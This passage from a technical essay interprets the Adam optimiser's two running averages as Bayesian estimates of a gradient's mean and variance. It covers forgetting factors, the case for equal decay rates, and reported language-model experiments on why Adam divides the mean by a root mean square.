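Here $\nu$ is the number of degrees of freedom, $\Psi$ sets the scale of the variance, and $\kappa$ controls how tightly the mean stays near $m_{\text{old}}$. Parshakova and colleagues choose $\kappa = \lambda$, $\Psi = \lambda\sigma^2_{\text{old}}$ and, in one dimension, $\nu = \lambda - 3$. Multiplying the two densities then gives

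$$p(m,\sigma^2) \propto (\sigma^2)^{-\lambda/2} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2}\Big[\sigma^2_{\text{old}} + (m-m_{\text{old}})^2\Big]\right)$$

The negative logarithm of this density is $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the old Gaussian to the new one, plus a constant. Minimising $J$ therefore maximises the likelihood times this prior, which is MAP estimation.

We can also interpret $\lambda$ as a number of gradients, because the likelihood of $\lambda$ separate gradients with average $m_{\text{old}}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{\text{old}}$ has exactly the same form as the formula. At $\beta = 0.9$, the old estimate therefore counts as much as nine observed gradients.

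The prior gives the mean a variance of $\sigma^2/\lambda$, which assumes that the mean can drift further in coordinates where the gradients are noisier. This is why $\sigma^2$ cancels from the momentum update. If the mean drifted at a rate unrelated to the noise, a good filter would need a different decay rate for each coordinate.

Penalised likelihood and MAP estimation also differ in how they respond to a change of variables. $J$ has the same minimiser whether we describe the spread by $\sigma^2$ or by $\log\sigma^2$. A probability density changes shape when its variables change, so its peak can move. In the earlier numerical example ($m_{\text{old}} = 0.5$, $\sigma^2_{\text{old}} = 1$, $\beta = 0.9$, $g = 2$), the posterior over $(m, \sigma^2)$ peaks at a variance of 1.1025, the same posterior over $(m, \log\sigma^2)$ peaks at 1.378, and the posterior mean of the variance is 2.205. All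 three are reasonable Bayesian estimates, but only the first agrees with Adam's averages. One reason Parshakova and colleagues give for choosing $\nu = \lambda - 3$ is that it makes the prior over $(m, \sigma^2)$ peak at the old estimate.

### From posterior to next prior

When a new gradient arrives, its likelihood contributes another factor $(\sigma^2)^{-1/2}$ and another squared distance. Completing the square combines the two distances:

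$$\lambda(m-m_{\text{old}})^2 + (g-m)^2 = (1+\lambda)(m-m_{\text{new}})^2 + \beta\,(g-m_{\text{old}})^2$$

where $m_{\text{new}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{new}}$ are the solved updates. Collecting terms gives the posterior

$$p(m,\sigma^2 \mid g) \propto (\sigma^2)^{-(1+\lambda)/2} \exp\!\left(-\frac{1+\lambda}{2\sigma^2}\Big[\sigma^2_{\text{new}} + (m-m_{\text{new}})^2\Big]\right)$$

This is the prior's formula with new estimates in place of the old ones and $1+\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$. Because the update preserves the prior's form, the prior is conjugate to the likelihood.

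If the optimiser used this posterior directly as its next prior, the count would keep growing. With a starting count of nine, successive gradients would receive weights of 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on, as in a Kalman filter without process noise. Parshakova and colleagues instead raise the posterior density to the power $\beta$ and renormalise it, which flattens the density without moving its peak. The exponent goes from $1+\lambda$ to $\beta(1+\lambda) = \lambda$, which restores the prior's original strength. At $\beta = 0.9$, the count goes from nine to ten when a gradient arrives and returns to nine before the next one.

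So the constant decay rate comes from forgetting rather than from Bayes' rule. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a learner that performs exact Bayesian updates does not forget. Roughly, by the paper's definition, a learner does not forget if updating on data drawn from its own predictions leaves its average forecast of the future unchanged. Approximate updates don't guarantee that the average stays the same.

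The count also explains Adam's correction for initialisation at zero, at least when both averages share one $\beta$. Suppose that the optimiser starts with a count of zero, meaning no prior information at all. Before gradient $t$, the count is $\beta + \beta^2 + \dots + \beta^{t-1}$, so that gradient receives the weight

$$\frac{1}{1+\beta+\dots+\beta^{t-1}} = \frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^t}$$

This is exactly its weight in the bias-corrected averages $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. Without the correction, the zeros count as real prior observations.

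Adam's update uses only point estimates, although the full posterior contains more information. In the numerical example, the posterior for the mean gradient is a Student-t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, centred on 0.65, and gives a probability of about 93% that the true gradient is positive. An optimiser could calculate this probability from the numbers it already stores, since $m$, $\sigma^2$ and $\beta$ determine the whole distribution. However, the posterior's width adds little data-specific information, because for a given $\sigma^2$ the mean always has posterior variance $(1-\beta)\sigma^2$.

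### When the prior is a real distribution

We can normalise the one-dimensional prior only if its total integral is finite. Integrating over $m$ leaves a function of the variance that falls off as $(\sigma^2)^{-(\lambda-1)/2}$ for large variances. The integral of this tail is finite only if $\lambda > 3$, which means $\beta > 0.75$. The usual values of $\beta$, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.999, satisfy this condition.

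For a gradient with $d$ coordinates and a full covariance matrix, the condition becomes

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} > 2d+1$$

or equivalently, the average's memory of $1/(1-\beta)$ steps must exceed $2d+2$. Intuitively, the prior needs enough imaginary observations to pin down a $d \times d$ matrix. With $\beta = 0.95$ the condition allows at most 8 coordinates, and with $\beta = 0.999$ at most 498. A network with 124 million weights would need a memory of about 248 million steps, whereas Parshakova and colleagues' own comparison of Adam variants on a small GPT-type model ran for 4,743. If the condition fails, $J$ still has the same unique minimum, but the function in the role of the prior is no longer a probability distribution. What remains is penalised maximum likelihood.

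This is less of a problem for Adam, which never uses a full covariance. For diagonal Gaussians, the KL divergence is a sum over coordinates, so the corresponding prior is a product of one-dimensional priors, each proper when $\beta > 0.75$. With this prior, the Bayesian recursion is exact for any number of weights, provided we treat each coordinate as a separate problem. Parshakova and colleagues instead start from the full covariance and restrict it to a diagonal matrix. They point out that this restriction breaks the exact recursion, although the estimates are the same.

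### Bayes' rule as a minimisation

Variational inference rests on a result by Zellner (1988), in *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem*. He treated inference as a rule that takes a prior and a likelihood as inputs and produces a distribution $q$ over the unknown $\theta$, together with the overall probability of the data. Measuring information by average log densities, he looked for the $q$ that makes the output information as close as possible to the input information. The solution is the ordinary posterior, for which the two are equal. In the form that Khan and Rue (2021), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, use, the posterior minimises

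$$F(q) = \mathbb E_q\big[-\log p(x\mid\theta)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

The proof takes one line. Substituting Bayes' rule for the product of prior and likelihood gives

$$F(q) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta\mid x)\big) - \log p(x)$$

and only the first term depends on $q$. Zellner used the calculus of variations, and Solomon Kullback, after whom the divergence is partly named, supplied the shorter argument in a published comment. Variational inference minimises $F$ over a manageable family of distributions when the exact posterior is too hard to compute.

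$F$ and $J$ look similar, since each has a data term and a KL term, but they differ in almost every detail:

| | Zellner's $F$ | The gradient objective $J$ |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | A distribution over $(m,\sigma^2)$ | A single pair $(m,\sigma^2)$ |
| Data term | Negative log-likelihood averaged over $q$ | Negative log-likelihood at one point |
| KL divergence compares | Two distributions over the unknowns | Two models of the gradient |
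| First argument of the KL | The new distribution | The old model |

The divergence in $F$ equals the average of $-\log p(\theta)$ under $q$, minus the entropy of $q$, which measures how spread out $q$ is. To get $J$ from $F$, we drop the entropy and evaluate everything else at a single point, which leaves $-\log p(g\mid m,\sigma^2) - \log p(m,\sigma^2)$, equal to $J$ up to a constant. We have to drop the entropy because concentrating $q$ on a point sends it to minus infinity and $F$ to plus infinity. Khan and Rue warn about this, and they interpret non-Bayesian point solutions as crude approximations of Bayesian ones. The entropy also gives the posterior its width, so "variational inference" describes $J$ only loosely, while Orvieto and Gower's other description, regularised maximum likelihood, is exact.

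Zellner's theorem also supports Bayes' rule less strongly than its wording suggests. José Bernardo, another commentator on the 1988 paper, was unconvinced by its measure of the information in a likelihood. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026) argue in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* that the solution is unique because of the chosen measure of information, not because of information processing in general.

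However, the same framework makes room for forgetting. In his reply to the comments, Zellner noted that giving the prior and the likelihood different weights, to reflect different quality, would produce a rule other than Bayes' theorem. If the log-prior has weight $\beta$ and the log-likelihood has weight one, the minimiser is

$$q(\theta) \propto p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)^\beta$$

When $p(\theta)$ is the previous posterior, this is the recursion for the gradient's mean and variance. Bruce Hill, also commenting on Zellner, asked statisticians who depart from Bayes' rule to state where the departure comes from. Here it comes from the fact that older gradients are out of date. But the value of $\beta$ is a judgement about how far out of date they are, and it doesn't follow from the likelihood or Bayes' rule.

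### Assumed density filtering

Assumed density filtering is an older method with a similar structure. *Expectation Propagation for approximate Bayesian inference* (2013) traces it to independent proposals in control engineering, statistics and artificial intelligence. It is used when the posterior becomes too complicated to store. After each observation, the filter applies Bayes' rule, then replaces the result with a simpler distribution $q$, chosen to minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\text{posterior}\,\|\,q)$, as *Expectation Propagation* (2014) sets out. If $q$ belongs to an exponential family, this means matching its average sufficient statistics to those of the posterior.

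One example is locating an object from measurements, some of which are unrelated clutter. Each measurement could be genuine or not, so the number of components in the exact posterior doubles with each one. Assumed density filtering keeps a single Gaussian and moves it further when the new measurement is more likely to be genuine.

For one coordinate of the gradient, this approximation is unnecessary because the Normal-Inverse-Wishart posterior already has the same form as the prior. The earlier derivation of the updates from a mixture uses the same kind of matching, but it approximates a distribution of gradients, whereas assumed density filtering approximates a distribution over the unknowns.

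Parshakova and colleagues introduce an approximation when they restrict a full covariance to a simpler structure, and they compare their procedure to this "update, then project" pattern. The order of the arguments in the KL divergence depends on which distributions we compare. The unrestricted Gaussian comes first when we compare models of the gradient, as the exact posterior does in assumed density filtering. If we instead describe the same projection using distributions over the mean and covariance, the unrestricted posterior comes second, so they classify the projection as variational.

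### Forgetting in place of a model of drift

Engineers used forgetting factors long before Adam. *SIFt-RLS* (2024) reviews the classical version, recursive least squares with exponential forgetting, which fits a linear model to a stream of data and gives exponentially smaller weights to older errors. If the model is a single constant, the long-run update moves the estimate a fraction $1-\beta$ of the way to each observation, so momentum is a special case. Forgetting also keeps Kalman filters responsive in economic forecasting. *Forgetting Approaches to Improve Forecasting* explains that it flattens the filter's covariance at each iteration, which prevents the filter from converging.

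Classical forgetting has a known failure called covariance windup. When new data carry no information about some direction, the filter keeps discarding past information about that direction, and the estimated uncertainty can grow without limit. This doesn't happen in the gradient model, because every step supplies an observation of every coordinate, even if the observed value is zero.

A full Bayesian filter would replace forgetting with an explicit model of how the unknown changes between observations. Azizi and Quinn (2015), in *Approximate Bayesian Filtering Using Stabilized Forgetting*, study what to do without such a model. Their prediction step chooses the distribution $f$ that minimises

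$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,\text{last posterior}) + (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,\text{alternative})$$

where the alternative contains whatever else is known about the unknown. The solution is proportional to the last posterior to the power $\beta$ times the alternative to the power $1-\beta$. A flat alternative gives the plain power step used for gradients. *Bayesian estimation of forgetting factor in adaptive filtering and change detection* reaches exponential forgetting from a related assumption, that the KL divergence between the parameter's distributions at successive times is bounded.

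Some forgetting rules do correspond to an explicit model. One such rule pulls the posterior part of the way back to the original prior at each step. *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes* (2026) rewrites this rule as a process that multiplies the unknown by $\sqrt{\beta}$ and adds noise whose variance is $1-\beta$ times the prior variance.

The power step has a similar equivalent if the noise variance $r$ is known. Raising a Gaussian with variance $s$ to the power $\beta$ changes its variance to $s/\beta$, which is the same as adding process noise of $s(1-\beta)/\beta$. In the long run $s = (1-\beta)r$, so the process noise is $(1-\beta)^2 r/\beta$, which for $\beta = 0.9$ is the $r/90$ found earlier. The forgetting rule is then equivalent to a random walk whose size depends on $\beta$ and $r$, not on a measurement of how fast the gradient actually moves.

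A poorly matched forgetting factor can substantially increase the error. Azizi and Quinn simulated a random walk with process noise and observation noise both equal to one. The exact Kalman filter tracked it best, though they judged that forgetting with a factor of 0.9 also performed well. In the long run, however, at least with a flat alternative, a factor of 0.9 gives an error variance of 4.3, compared with 1.14 for a factor of 0.7 and 0.62 for the Kalman filter. In a later simulation with a different kind of data, they used 0.9 for a slowly changing quantity and 0.2 for a quickly changing one.

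Real gradients don't follow an undirected random walk either, because the optimiser causes much of their movement. For a single weight $w$ with loss $\tfrac12 h w^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, the gradient is $hw$, so changing the weight by $\Delta$ changes the gradient by $h\Delta$. A filter with a model of training could shift its predicted mean by that amount before the next batch arrives. Forgetting only widens the distribution around the old mean, so the estimate lags. If the true gradient falls by $\delta$ at every step, the running average settles $\lambda\delta$ above it, which is nine steps' worth of change at $\beta = 0.9$ and nineteen at $\beta = 0.95$.

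## When Adam's two averages are a mean and a variance

If both of Adam's running averages use the same decay rate, subtracting the squared mean $m^2$ from the second-moment average $v$ gives the variance estimate, $\sigma^2 = v - m^2$. With Adam's default rates, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $m$ covers about ten steps and $v$ about a thousand. The subtraction then combines averages over different stretches of training, and the result can be negative.

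### Why the rates must match

Orvieto and Gower prove that no other choice of rates rescues the interpretation. Suppose that, for every possible sequence of gradients,

$$v_t = m_t^2 + c \times \text{(a running average of squared deviations)}, \qquad c > 0$$

This holds only if $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. When both rates equal $\beta$, it follows from the identity derived earlier, with $c = \beta$ and $g_t - m_{t-1}$ as the deviation.

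A short argument shows why unequal rates fail. Let $p_k = (1-\beta_1)\beta_1^k$ and $q_k = (1-\beta_2)\beta_2^k$ be the weights that the two averages give to the gradient from $k$ steps ago. After a long history, both sets of weights sum to one, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$m_t^2 = \Big(\sum_k p_k\, g_{t-k}\Big)^2 \le \Big(\sum_k \frac{p_k^2}{q_k}\Big)\, v_t, \qquad \sum_k \frac{p_k^2}{q_k} = 1 + \sum_k \frac{(p_k-q_k)^2}{q_k}$$

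The sum equals one only when the two sets of weights are the same, which requires equal rates, and otherwise it exceeds one. Some gradient sequences come as close as we like to the bound, so when the rates differ, $m^2$ is larger than $v$ for at least one of them. An average of squares can't be negative, so no formula of the required kind can reproduce $v$ on that sequence.

The sum also tells us how badly a given pair of rates can fail. When $\beta_1^2 < \beta_2$, the largest possible value of $m^2/v$ is

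$$\frac{(1-\beta_1)^2\,\beta_2}{(1-\beta_2)(\beta_2-\beta_1^2)}$$

and when $\beta_1^2 \ge \beta_2$ there is no upper limit.

| $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | Largest $m^2/v$ | Largest step ratio $\lvert m\rvert/\sqrt v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.36 | 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 52.9 | 7.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | unlimited | unlimited |

The decay rates 0.9 and 0.95, a common choice for language models, violate the variance interpretation only mildly. With them, $m^2$ exceeds $v$ by at most 36%, which happens when the gradient keeps its sign and grows by about 5.6% at every step. With the original defaults, $m^2$ can be more than fifty times $v$.

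Other theories of Adam lead to other relations between the rates. *How to Set β₁, β₂ in Adam* (Nguyen, 2026) studies Adam as a case of Follow-the-Regularized-Leader, a class of online learning algorithms. Earlier analyses of this kind required $\beta_1 = \sqrt{\beta_2}$, which pairs 0.9 with 0.81 and gives the squares a shorter memory than the mean. The limit on $m^2/v$ disappears at exactly this relation. Nguyen's more general analysis removes the requirement. Equal rates are special for the mean-and-variance interpretation, but a convergence proof may need a different relation.

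### One large gradient after many zeros

To see what a negative variance does to a step, suppose that a weight receives zero gradients for thousands of steps and then a single gradient $G$. This is roughly what happens to the weights that represent a rare word, since they get no gradient from a batch that doesn't contain it. Before $G$ arrives, both averages are zero.

| | $\beta_1=0.9,\ \beta_2=0.999$ | $\beta_1=\beta_2=0.9$ |
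|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate $m$ | $0.1\,G$ | $0.1\,G$ |
| Second-moment average $v$ | $0.001\,G^2$ | $0.1\,G^2$ |
| Implied variance $v-m^2$ | $-0.009\,G^2$ | $0.09\,G^2$ |
| Step ratio $\lvert m\rvert/\sqrt v$ | 3.16 | 0.316 |

With the default rates, Adam moves the weight by more than three times the learning rate based on one observation, which is ten times as far as with equal rates. Neither step depends on the size of $G$, as long as it is large compared with $\varepsilon$.

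With the default settings, if all later gradients are zero, the implied variance stays negative for eleven steps, counting the one on which $G$ arrived, because $m$ has to decay before its square falls below $v$. The weight moves about 32 times the learning rate in total, compared with about 6 times for equal decay rates.

The larger movement isn't necessarily bad for training, because a weight that rarely receives a gradient may need large steps when one comes. But a mean and a variance estimated from this history would give no statistical reason for so much confidence in $G$.

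### Two models with separate forgetting

Unequal rates still allow a weaker Bayesian interpretation. The Gaussian with fixed variance produces $m$, and the Gaussian with its mean fixed at zero produces $v$. Each model can have its own KL weight, which at the default rates is $\lambda_1 = 9$ for $m$ and $\lambda_2 = 999$ for $v$. Both averages then solve well-defined problems, in which the old estimate counts as much as 9 gradients for $m$ and 999 for $v$.

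Under this interpretation, no single model describes the gradient. One model estimates its mean, while the other estimates its variance by assuming that the mean is zero. Adam divides the estimated mean by the square root of the estimated variance, and neither model justifies doing so.

The inconsistency does little harm in steady conditions. If the gradients are independent with constant mean and noise variance $\tau^2$, the long-run average of $v - m^2$ is $2\beta_1\tau^2/(1+\beta_1)$, whatever the value of $\beta_2$. For $\beta_1 = 0.9$ this is $0.947\tau^2$. A longer memory for the squares also makes $v$ fluctuate less. For zero-mean Gaussian gradients, its standard deviation is 32% of its average at $\beta_2 = 0.9$, but only 3% at $\beta_2 = 0.999$. The inconsistency becomes a problem when the gradient's scale changes faster than the slower average can follow, and how often that happens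 in training is an empirical question.

### What happened in the language-model runs

Orvieto and Gower started by asking which simplification of Adam could match it, rather than from the theorem. The latest version of their paper reports training more than 1,500 language models to find out. The table below adds RMSprop to the perplexities quoted earlier for models with 160 million parameters, for which they tuned learning rates, momentum and clipping. The third column gives each optimiser's loss (the natural logarithm of its perplexity) minus Adam's.

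| Optimiser | Validation perplexity | Loss above Adam's |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 21.86 | 0 |
| Signum | 23.23 | 0.06 |
| RMSprop | 27.04 | 0.21 |
| SGD with momentum, gradient size capped | 37.76 | 0.55 |
| SGD with momentum | 53.62 | 0.90 |

RMSprop lacks Adam's average of gradients and Signum lacks its average of squared gradients, so each comparison with Adam removes one average. Removing the latter hurts performance less, at least when the sign controls the step size instead. Signum closes 96% of the perplexity gap between plain SGD with momentum and Adam. The remaining gap of 0.06 is still substantial for models of the same size trained on the same data, and Orvieto and Gower set out to explain it.

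To check that the ranking wasn't an accident of one configuration, they varied the batch size and sequence length, used a second dataset (FineWeb), doubled the number of training tokens, removed clipping, and trained models with 410 million parameters. Signed momentum consistently performed better than SGD and worse than Adam.

Setting $\beta_1 = \beta_2$ was the only simplification that kept nearly all of Adam's performance. The best shared rate came close to the best result from tuning the two rates separately, and it leaves one number to tune instead of two. We can therefore treat a well-tuned Adam as an estimator of mean and variance without giving up much performance, though this doesn't show that the performance comes from the estimation.

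A further experiment tests the variance term more directly. With equal rates, Adam's step is

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt v} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+\sigma^2}}$$

Orvieto and Gower replaced $\sigma^2$ with a constant. A constant of zero gives Signum, and a very large one gives ordinary momentum with a rescaled learning rate, so the experiment covers a range of optimisers between the two. No constant they tried matched Adam, which suggests that the amount of smoothing around the sign function has to vary between weights or over time. This supports the claim that $\sigma^2$ contributes to Adam's performance, although it may help for reasons other than being a variance.

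### Small batches

The case for equal rates weakens as batches shrink, a limitation Orvieto and Gower acknowledge in their study. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (2026), Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, including Orvieto, compared Adam with SGD on language, images, genomes and graphs, using equal rates for Adam throughout their main experiments. They report that tuning $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ separately improves Adam further for batch sizes approaching one.

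Their own use of equal rates is weak evidence for equal rates. They say they chose them because this leaves Adam with the same number of settings to tune as SGD and matches the signed-momentum method in their theory. They also cite Marek and colleagues (2025), who found that the best $\beta_2$ rises as the batch size falls, with signs of a similar trend for $\beta_1$.

Part of the trend arises because a decay rate sets the length of the average in steps, and a step on a smaller batch covers fewer examples. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and batches of 256 examples, the average covers about 20 batches, or 5,120 examples. Keeping the same coverage with a batch size of one takes a rate of about 0.9998. The same adjustment would raise both decay rates together, so it doesn't explain why they should separate.

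The separation may come from the noise. With tiny batches, the squared mean of a gradient is usually a small fraction of its mean square, so $v$ is almost entirely variance, whatever the value of $\beta_2$. A long memory then makes the variance estimate steadier and has little downside, provided that the noise level changes slowly. The mean estimate still has to adjust as the weights move. If this explanation is right, the small-batch results are evidence against using equal rates for training, but not against estimating a variance. They would suggest that the mean and the variance drift at different speeds, which a single forgetting factor can't represent.

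Even where equal rates work well, we still have to choose the shared value. In *Refresh-Scaling the Memory of Balanced Adam*, Fernandez-Hernandez, Pérez-Corral and colleagues base it on the length of training. They multiply $1-\beta$ by the effective length of training, estimated from the validation results, to get the number of times that Adam renews its statistics. At $\beta = 0.95$ and an effective length of 10,000 steps, the count is 500. Keeping the same count over 20,000 steps would require $\beta = 0.975$. A Kalman filter would instead set the rate from the ratio of drift to noise, so the two rules agree only if longer runs also have slower drift relative to their noise.

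### An explanation from gradient scale

The same five researchers had earlier proposed a different reason why equal rates help. In *Why Adam Works Better with β₁ = β₂* (January 2026), Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues argued that equal rates make Adam's step insensitive to gradual changes in the size of the gradient during training. A constant rescaling of all gradients makes no difference to Adam anyway.

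Their derivation replaces the discrete steps with continuous time. The two averages follow

$$\tau_1 m' = -m + g, \qquad \tau_2 v' = -v + g^2$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are memory lengths, about $1/(1-\beta_1)$ and $1/(1-\beta_2)$ steps. Let $\delta = g'/g$ be the relative rate at which the gradient grows. Both averages lag behind, and to first order in $\delta$,

$$m \approx g\,(1-\tau_1\delta), \qquad v \approx g^2(1-2\tau_2\delta)$$

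Taking the square root of $v$ halves its correction, so the step ratio becomes

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt v} \approx \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\big[1+(\tau_2-\tau_1)\,\delta\big]$$

If the two averages have equal memory, the numerator and denominator of Adam's update are out of date by the same proportion, so the errors cancel. If the average of squared gradients has the longer memory, Adam takes steps that are too long while gradients grow and too short while they shrink. With the default decay rates, gradient growth of 0.01% per step makes each step nearly 10% longer.

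To test this, they trained six combinations of network and dataset, including small language models and image classifiers, with every pair of rates from 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. They measured how much the overall size of the update changed from one step to the next, after smoothing. For a fixed $\beta_1$, setting $\beta_2 = \beta_1$ gave the smoothest run in every case for four of the six combinations, and in 78% and 75% of cases for the other two. For NanoGPT, a small language model, trained on WikiText with $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the average change was 0.63 with equal rates, 1.06 with $\beta_2 = 0.99$ and 1.15 with $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

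The pattern is less consistent if we fix $\beta_2$ instead. With $\beta_2 = 0.99$, both NanoGPT experiments were smoothest at $\beta_1 = 0.999$, not at the matching value of 0.99. But in the image classifiers, a $\beta_1$ larger than $\beta_2$ was often disastrous, with the measure rising above 300,000 for one network. The unlimited ratio in the earlier table suggests why. If $\beta_1 = 0.99$ and $\beta_2 = 0.9$, and a single large gradient is followed by zeros, $v$ decays much faster than $m$. The ratio $m/\sqrt v$ then grows by about 4.4% per step, from 0.03 to roughly 160 after 200 steps.

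Smoothness is also not the goal of training. In five of the six combinations, the smoothest setting was 0.999 for both rates, but Fernández-Hernández and colleagues mention that values around 0.95 work well in practice. In the revised version of their paper, they acknowledge the difference between smooth updates and good validation performance, and narrow their claim to the lag term $(\tau_2-\tau_1)\delta$.

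A more basic limit is that the derivation assumes a smooth gradient that keeps its sign, for which Adam's step is close to $\pm 1$ times the learning rate. Stochastic gradients often change sign from batch to batch. For pure noise and $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the step size is typically about 0.23 times the learning rate, so an expansion around the sign of the gradient doesn't describe that regime.

### Whether the two accounts compete

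For a smooth gradient, the scale result follows from the variance identity. With equal rates, $v - m^2$ is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. It therefore has no term proportional to $\delta$, since such a term would change sign between a growing and a shrinking gradient, and its leading term is of order $\delta^2$. Without noise, $\sigma^2$ is approximately $(\tau\delta g)^2$, the spread caused by the gradient's own drift, and the step ratio is about $(1 - \tau^2\delta^2/2)$ times the gradient's sign. With unequal rates, the first-order lag and the negative variance are the same defect, because $v$ lags further behind a growing gradient and $m^2$ overtakes it.

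When there is noise, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues emphasise the value of Adam's resemblance to a sign method, whereas Orvieto and Gower attribute its advantage to its departure from one. When a smooth gradient keeps its sign, Signum's step doesn't depend on the gradient's size, so Signum is even less sensitive to scale than Adam with equal rates. It still performed worse than Adam. Insensitivity to scale therefore can't fully explain Adam's performance, although it could still explain why equal rates do better than very unequal ones.

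The experiment that replaces $\sigma^2$ with a constant doesn't distinguish between the two accounts, because performance should suffer under either. The change removes the variance estimate, but it also makes the step depend on the gradient's scale, since a constant that is large relative to small gradients is negligible relative to large ones.

A cleaner test would divide $m$ by a running average of $|g|$ with the same decay rate. The step would be just as insensitive to a smooth change of scale, but its denominator would contain no variance in the sense of the theorem. If this optimiser matched Adam on sparse or heavy-tailed gradients, where the average absolute value and the root mean square differ most, the variance would look unnecessary. Full-batch training is another test, because it removes the sampling noise and leaves only drift. Fernández-Hernández and colleagues include full-batch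 runs on a small digit-recognition network with 3,466 parameters in their revised paper, but use them to measure the terms of the decomposition. Comparing the final losses of equal and unequal decay rates in full-batch training, on a model large enough for the choice to matter, would show how much of the benefit remains when there is no noise to estimate.

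## From estimates to a step: why divide the mean by a root mean square

The objective $J$ gives a mean $m$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each coordinate of the gradient, but it doesn't determine the optimiser's step. Adam with equal decay rates uses $m/\sqrt{m^2+\sigma^2}$, but Orvieto and Gower don't explain this choice. Explaining it requires a further criterion for a good step.

A natural requirement is that multiplying the loss by a positive constant should leave the step unchanged. The step can then depend on $m$ and $\sigma$ only through the signal-to-noise ratio $z = m/\sigma$, so it must be the learning rate times some function of $z$. SGD with momentum fails this requirement because its step is proportional to $m$. The table compares four candidates.

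| Rule | Function of $z$ | $z=0.5$ | $z=1$ | $z=2$ | $z=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signum | $\mathrm{sign}(z)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected sign under Gaussian noise | $\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$ | 0.383 | 0.683 | 0.954 | 1.000 |
| Adam with equal decay rates | $z/\sqrt{1+z^2}$ | 0.447 | 0.707 | 0.894 | 0.995 |
| Mean over standard deviation | $z$ | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The objective $J$ is compatible with all four functions, since it determines $z$ and nothing else about the step. Each argument below is meant to single out one of them.

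### Confidence in the sign

Balles and Hennig (2018), in *Dissecting Adam*, split Adam's step into a direction and a damping factor:

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt v} = \mathrm{sign}(m)\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/m^2}}$$

The factor is close to one when the mean is large relative to the noise and close to zero when the noise dominates. To find out what it ought to be, they imagine an optimiser that wants to follow the sign of the true gradient but sees only a noisy gradient, whose sign is correct with probability $\rho$. If the optimiser multiplies the noisy sign by $\gamma$, it misses its target by $1-\gamma$ when the sign is right and by $1+\gamma$ when it is wrong. The expected squared error is

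$$\rho(1-\gamma)^2 + (1-\rho)(1+\gamma)^2 = 1 - 2\gamma(2\rho-1) + \gamma^2$$

which is smallest at $\gamma = 2\rho - 1$. An optimiser that is certain of the sign should take a full step, one that is right 60% of the time should take a fifth of a step, and one that is guessing shouldn't move.

With Gaussian noise, $\rho$ depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio $z$, and the damped sign equals $\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$, where erf is the error function used to calculate Gaussian probabilities. Adam's function is within 0.065 of this for every $z$. Balles and Hennig report in the supplement to the preprint version of *Dissecting Adam* (2017) that the exact function and Adam's performed almost identically. Dadsetan and colleagues shorten the argument by letting $\rho$ be the probability that the gradient is positive. Then $2\rho-1$ is the mean of a variable that equals $+1$ with probability $\rho$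 and $-1$ otherwise, and the mean minimises expected squared error. This form doesn't need Gaussian noise, although calculating $\rho$ from $z$ requires assuming some distribution.

This is the best available argument for the shape of Adam's step, but it depends on squared error, which nothing in the estimation problem favours. With absolute error instead, the best guess is the full sign whenever $\rho$ exceeds one half, which is Signum's step.

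Balles and Hennig also add the caveat that the argument concerns the sign of a single gradient, whereas Adam uses the sign of $m$, which is more reliable because it is an average. For independent gradients with a constant mean, the long-run variance of $m$ at $\beta = 0.9$ is only $\sigma^2/19$. For a coordinate with $z = 0.5$, a single gradient has the right sign often enough to justify a factor of 0.38, but the sign of $m$ justifies 0.97. Applied to $m$, the criterion therefore gives something close to Signum except where the noise is very large. The posterior distribution over the mean also supports a larger step than Adam's in the running numerical example. It gives a 93% chance that the true gradient is positive, which would justify a step of about 0.85, while Adam takes 0.53.

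The supplement to *Dissecting Adam* tests a version of Adam that uses the smaller variance of $m$ in the damping factor. It matched ordinary Adam on the CIFAR-100 image dataset. On the simpler CIFAR-10 it was marginally slower at first but later reached a lower training loss. The test also equalised the decay rates, corrected a bias in the variance estimate and removed $\varepsilon$, so we can't attribute the small gain to the variance of $m$ alone.

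The same reasoning gives a damping factor for SGD. If the target is the gradient itself instead of its sign, the best multiplier for a noisy gradient with mean $\mu$ is

$$\gamma = \frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2} = \frac{z^2}{1+z^2}$$

where $z$ is now $\mu/\sigma$. This is the square of Adam's factor, so it damps harder: 0.2 at $z = 0.5$, 0.5 at $z = 1$ and 0.8 at $z = 2$. As training approaches a minimum, the gradient shrinks relative to its noise and the factor shrinks with it. Balles and Hennig prove that, for smooth and strongly convex losses, SGD with the exact factor converges at a rate of $1/t$ without any manual reduction of the learning rate. In practice the optimiser has to estimate the factor, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

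Balles and Hennig tested the sign and the damping separately by comparing momentum SGD, momentum SGD with damping (M-SVAG), signed momentum and Adam on four problems. Three were image classification problems, and the fourth was to train a small recurrent network to predict the text of *War and Peace* one character at a time. They tuned the learning rate for each method and repeated the best setting with ten random seeds.

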